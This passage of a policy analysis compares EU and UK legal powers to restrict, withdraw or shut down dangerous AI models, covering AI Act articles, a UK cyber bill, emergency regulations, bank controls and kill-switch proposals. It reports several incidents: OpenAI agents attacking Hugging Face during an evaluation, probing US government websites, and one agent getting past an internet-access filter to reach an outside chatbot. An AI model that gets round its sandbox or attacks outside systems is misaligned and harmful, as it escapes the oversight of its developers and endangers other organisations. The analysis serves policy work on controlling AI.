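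This order is useful while the authority is still investigating, because it keeps the eventual exit from becoming harder, but it does nothing about harm already under way. It puts little burden on the bank and is easy to reverse. An authority could even justify it for a model that was dangerous mainly outside finance, if another authority might soon switch the model off, since each new use would add to the disruption from a shutdown.

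#### No power to act without approval

An approval requirement is well suited to the agent that pays invoices. The bank would let the agent propose payments but not make them. It should do this by changing the agent's access rights, because the model may not always follow an instruction to ask first.

The number of staff the bank needs depends on which actions they have to approve. If an agent takes 6,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the bank needs 13 people working eight-hour days. If only 600 of those actions move money or change customers' records, two people could check them.

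People who approve hundreds of correct proposals may stop reading them. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms also questioned whether keeping a human in the loop would remain viable as agentic AI spreads. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. One such limit is a circuit breaker, which automatically stops a system when it crosses a preset threshold. A bank could, for instance, cut off an agent that made more than 20 payments in a minute. The Bank recorded that members of the AI Consortium suggested circuit breakers for some high-risk uses.

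Few firms have given agents broad autonomy, so an approval order would currently change little at most firms. Such an order would be much less suited to the model that corrupts loan records, because a tired employee could approve a wrong figure as easily as a right one.

#### Replacement of one model

Replacing the model deals with a fault in the model itself and lets the bank keep the rest of its supplier's services. The bank still has to test the new model before relying on it.

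The order has to describe the model carefully. If it names only one version, the supplier could move banks to a newer version with the same fault, but an order covering all the developer's models would make banks give up some that nobody has criticised. An authority could name the faulty version and any model the developer built from it, but only the developer may know which those are. A recommendation or direction could require the supplier to tell its customers which models are affected, which is another use of designating it.

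Checking compliance could also be difficult. Lewis Silkin notes that UK firms reported stronger controls before deploying an AI system than afterwards, and that continuing monitoring was much less common. A bank might replace the model and then fail to notice when a supplier's update restored it.

#### Full suspension

Full suspension is justified if nobody understands the fault, or if the model can do serious damage even when it only gives advice. It also needs the best preparation. The survey found that only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans, and a UK prohibition notice would fail if it threatened financial stability.

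Authorities could begin with a small number of firms. The ten UK respondents with the most AI systems had 62% of the highly material ones, so three regulators could reach most of the important uses in the survey by contacting ten firms. Those firms may have more staff and better fallbacks than smaller banks. But if they are also the largest banks, a mistake in the timing would affect millions of customers, so the regulators would first need to know which of the ten could manage without the model.

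## Powers that act on the AI developer or its host

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers withdraw general-purpose AI models from the EU market or face a fine. The UK has no power written for this purpose. A bill still before Parliament at the start of December 2026 would let ministers give national security directions to data centres and some technology companies. In a severe emergency, ministers could also try to use a 2004 law. These powers can apply to the company that makes or runs a model, so they could also stop its use outside finance.

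### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains.

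The European Commission's *Article 93* contains three measures that it can request from a model's provider:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with its request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Act has no daily penalty for these cases, and the Commission cannot itself switch the model off. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine from the model in Europe could pay and keep offering it, at least until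 the Commission began proceedings for a second fine.

#### The steps before a withdrawal

A case may begin with an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought and the deadline. The AI Office can test the model under Article 92 if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can ask for access through the model's normal interface or for the source code.

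Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Only the second measure listed in Article 93 explicitly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a withdrawal without testing the model first, if this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still need evidence that a milder measure would not work, and a court would probably expect it to explain why it had skipped the test.

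#### Acting before the investigation ends

The AI Act gives the Commission no separate power to order interim measures against a model provider. Lawmakers had a precedent for one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But Article 93 of the AI Act sets no minimum duration for a restriction, so the Commission could arguably request one for two months while it tested the model.

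Article 94 normally gives the provider at least ten working days to comment on a proposed measure, a right taken from the EU's general law on product safety checks. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision. If the Commission already has its evidence, an ordinary case would therefore take at least about two weeks from the proposed measure, and an urgent one perhaps a few days.

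#### What Article 93 may not cover

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Until then, the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing an older model on the ground that its provider had breached those rules.

Article 93 is even harder to apply to a model that its developer uses only in its own tests, because withdrawal means taking something off the market and the Act largely excludes research and testing before release. It would therefore be a weak basis for stopping an internal evaluation such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

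No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has become public in the four months since the powers began.

### National powers over AI systems

Article 79 lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, act against AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a company in Spain sells a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines, and the Spanish authority suspects that its advice is dangerous. The authority first evaluates the chatbot. If the chatbot breaches the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the chatbot in Spain.

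Spain then informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must act against the chatbot too. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months to decide.

Banning the chatbot would not stop the developer of the underlying model from selling that model to other companies. If one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can use a market surveillance authority's powers over the system. For high-risk systems that banks use in financial services, such as credit scoring, the market surveillance authority is normally the bank's supervisor. That supervisor could one day choose between an Article 79 measure and a DORA order, but the EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027.

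The Italian order against ChatGPT in 2023 relied on data protection law, which remains available. But a data protection authority can act only where there is a problem with personal data, and a model could help attackers break into a bank without any such problem.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported on 30 November that the government still planned to pass it, and IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" on 1 December.

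#### Directions on national security grounds

Part 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation to do or stop doing something, if the direction was necessary for national security and proportionate. An organisation that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A financial regulator's direction carries a much weaker threat because there is no fine for disobeying it.

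The Bill would regulate many data centres as essential services, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* describes. It would also cover cloud companies, outsourced IT providers and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. A minister could therefore probably direct a British data centre to stop running a particular model.

It is less clear whether a minister could direct the model's developer. In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of digital services, to find out whether it already included generative models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Even then, a regulator would have to designate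 the developer before a minister could direct it.

The government proposed 64 amendments in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. One describes the circumstances for a direction simply as those "involving a risk to national security interests". Another adds vendor directions, which could bar essential services from buying from a risky supplier, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). A vendor direction would apply to the supplier's customers, much as an Article 42 order does.

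Parliament may find it hard to check how ministers use these powers. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether a parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted for security reasons. The minister said yes. Two weeks later, Spencer raised the question again after receiving a letter, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

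#### The proposed power for an AI emergency

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct power in an amendment that would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs backed the proposal, which included shutdown equipment, drills and a right to challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The government did not endorse it.

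Even if Parliament had accepted it, the amendment would only have allowed later regulations to create the power. Ministers could not have used the power in an emergency before those regulations were in force.

The Commons finished its main debates on the Bill in June without adding the clause. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Clement-Jones proposed a shutdown power in the Lords in September. That month ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

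The measures that followed were weaker. On 12 October the government announced plans to strengthen the Bill against AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, who objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed a clause to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

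Smith describes this clause as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, calls it too narrow in *Cyber security* because it applies only after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. On either account, the clause would help the government investigate a dangerous model but not stop it.

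### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make temporary regulations in an emergency. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including prohibiting specified activities and taking or destroying property. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay, so a halt could begin the same day.

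The government would have to meet three conditions:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. It must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to communications or to supplies of money, food, water or energy.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some effect of the emergency, and the need is urgent.
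- Existing law might not be effective enough, or relying on it would risk serious delay.

AI agents that were shutting down payment systems across the country would probably meet the first condition, because people could lose access to money. A model that had only done badly in a safety test would not meet it unless experts could explain what damage was about to follow, which seriously limits anyone who wants to stop a model before it does harm.

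Whether the third condition is met depends on who runs the model. If the Treasury had designated the company under the financial regime, the Bank of England might be able to issue a direction the same day, and ministers would have to explain why that was not enough. If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law, ministers will also have to explain why any directions available under it are not enough. Emergency regulations are therefore most useful against a company that no other power covers.

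The regulations must also be proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights. A three-day halt while engineers removed a model from payment systems would fit these limits well, but an indefinite ban on training large models would not.

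Enforcement would be easiest against a data centre in Britain, because police could go there. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, which is unlikely to deter a company whose managers and computers are all in California. No government is known to have used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on other legislation.

### The alternatives compared

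The times below exclude evidence collection, except for the 238-day figure, which runs from the end of an examination. Those for the financial powers also exclude the time customers need to leave.

| Power | Trigger | Addressee | Earliest effect | Territorial reach | Review | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Model provider | About two weeks; days if urgent | EU market | EU courts | None public |
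| AI Act, Article 79 | System presents a risk and breaches the Act | Provider or another company responsible for the system | Up to 15 working days to correct it, then a provisional ban | One country, then possibly the whole EU | National courts | None known |
| UK Bill, national security direction | Necessary for national security and proportionate | Regulated organisations, including data centres | Possibly the same day | Mainly the UK | Probably judicial review | Not yet law |
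| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Serious emergency, urgent need, inadequate existing law | Anyone the regulations cover | Same day | The UK | Parliament and the courts | None known |
| DORA, Article 42 | Uncorrected risk at a critical provider | Financial firms | About 35 days from the draft recommendation; 238 ordinarily | Financial firms in the EU | National or EU courts | None public |
| UK financial direction | Necessary or expedient for a regulator's objective | Designated provider | Same day | Provider's services, but hard to enforce abroad | Upper Tribunal | None public |
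| UK prohibition notice | Provider's breach, and no threat to financial stability | Provider, firms or both | About 45 days if nobody challenges | UK financial sector | Upper Tribunal, which delays the ban | None public |

Article 93 is the most suitable EU power for a model that endangers the public and has a known developer. It covers the model in every sector and does not require the developer to be on a list of critical financial providers. The UK's fastest powers require either a prior designation or a grave emergency, so ministers could be sure that a model was dangerous and still have no clear power over its developer.

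### What remains after a service stops

Suppose a developer runs a model in 30 data centres, three of them in Britain. If a minister orders those three to stop running it, the developer can send British customers' requests to data centres in Ireland or the United States, and most customers will notice only a slightly slower reply. An order to the host is effective if the model runs nowhere else or if the danger comes from the host's computers, for example because an agent is using them to attack other companies. Otherwise the authority needs an order to the developer, and may also have to ask internet companies to block access.

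An order to the developer can cover all 30 data centres, but other companies may hold copies of the model. Each cloud company that sells access to it may need a separate instruction, and a customer may have installed it on its own computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Orders will not stop a stolen copy from running.

Openly released models are the hardest to stop. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If an authority learned of a danger a week after release, thousands of copies might already exist, and users might have altered and renamed some of them.

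Under Article 93, the Commission could still ask the developer to withdraw such a model. This would remove the official download and stop updates, but not delete existing copies. A very large model needs expensive hardware, so most people would have to rent computers to run it, and authorities could ask cloud companies to refuse. Smaller models run on an ordinary office computer, so banks and hospitals may gain more from fixing the weaknesses these models can exploit than from trying to track down copies.

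### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped voluntarily

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work without an order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

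On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

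These pauses covered work that most of the legal powers hardly reach. OpenAI extended its pause from one run to nearly all work of this kind on its best models within five days, without having to prove to a court that the work was dangerous. A developer also knows which computers are running which model, while an authority would first have to find out.

The evidence is much weaker for services that customers use. Reports described the September pause mainly as a halt to training, and stopping a training run does not cut off any bank or hospital. The companies also reported on themselves, and outsiders could not easily check that everything had stopped. The July pause did not prevent the September incident, and each company decided when it was safe to restart. A developer that feared losing its lead might restart earlier than a regulator would like, or not pause at all.

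### Proposals for a general power to halt AI

Proposals for a halt power differ in scope. Sobel's clause would let one government shut down a data centre or an AI system on its own territory. Kelly also mentions a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States. Some people in the industry support the idea. Richard Wainwright of Okta, a login management company, called for kill switches to be considered for the British bill and said "everyone wants a 'big red button'", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

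Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, have studied a much larger halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to stop dangerous training and use across many countries. Its measures include tracking advanced chips, concentrating them in a few registered data centres, letting inspectors monitor what runs there and preventing the theft or release of dangerous models' weights.

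They argue that governments should build this capacity before they agree to a halt, because much of it would take too long to create in a crisis. The argument is persuasive even for a much smaller power, because a minister who does not know which data centres run a model cannot send them an order. But this capacity would also give governments a great deal of information about who uses advanced computers and for what, and many companies and countries would oppose it for that reason alone.

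#### Stopping the wrong model

A government might halt a harmless model, particularly in the first hours of an attack. The Fable 5 suspension may have been such a case, if Anthropic's own tests were right.

Suppose a three-day halt costs the economy £150 million and would prevent a £2 billion attack only if the government has identified the right model. The halt is worth its cost if the chance that the government has the right model is above 7.5%. But if the government ordered a halt whenever the chance was just above 7.5%, it would stop the wrong model about 12 times out of 13. Companies would soon stop believing its warnings, and voters might demand that it give up the power.

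Supporters of a halt power can reply that a short halt is easy to reverse and that the law can make it expire automatically, as emergency regulations do. This reply is enough to justify a halt of up to three days. After that, the harm from the halt keeps growing and the government has had time to collect better evidence, so it should have to meet a stricter test to extend the halt.

#### Misuse by ministers

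A minister could use a halt to punish a company for criticising the government or to help a competitor. The California judgment against the ban on Anthropic makes this a realistic worry.

The High Court challenge in Sobel's proposal addresses this, although a company could lose days of business before a hearing. The law could also require independent technical experts to confirm the danger beforehand, or a judge to approve the halt within 24 hours. Secrecy weakens all of these safeguards. If a minister can redact the reasons for a shutdown, the company may not know what evidence it has to answer.

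#### Interrupting essential services

Shutting down a whole data centre could do more damage than the dangerous AI agent it runs, because the same data centre may also run a hospital's appointments and a bank's payments. Sobel's clause allows ministers to shut down only the AI system, which should usually be enough. Switching off the whole building makes sense mainly if nobody can isolate the system, or if it has taken control of the computers around it.

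The drills in the proposal would help here, because a practice shutdown shows what else stops working. The shutdown equipment also creates a danger, since an attacker who gained control of it could close a data centre. A switch that staff have to operate on site is slower than a remote one but much harder to attack.

#### Losing ground to other countries

If Britain halts a model and other countries do not, British companies lose it while their competitors keep it. Developers might also release new models later in a country whose ministers can switch them off. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no halt power when these delays occurred. The delays suggest that regulation can slow access somewhat, but a rule that applies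 to every release, such as compulsory testing, seems more likely to delay a release than a power that ministers might never use.

The institute responds that countries should halt together, so that none gains by continuing. That would remove much of the objection, but only if each government could check that the others had stopped. This is why so many of the institute's measures concern monitoring chips.

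Britain also depends on models that foreign companies develop and run. Kelly reports criticism that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" while British firms rely so heavily on foreign technology. The Fable 5 suspension showed that a foreign government can cut off British users without asking the British government. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy that would have covered reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A strategy might have shown which essential services would need a replacement model first, though it would not have supplied one.
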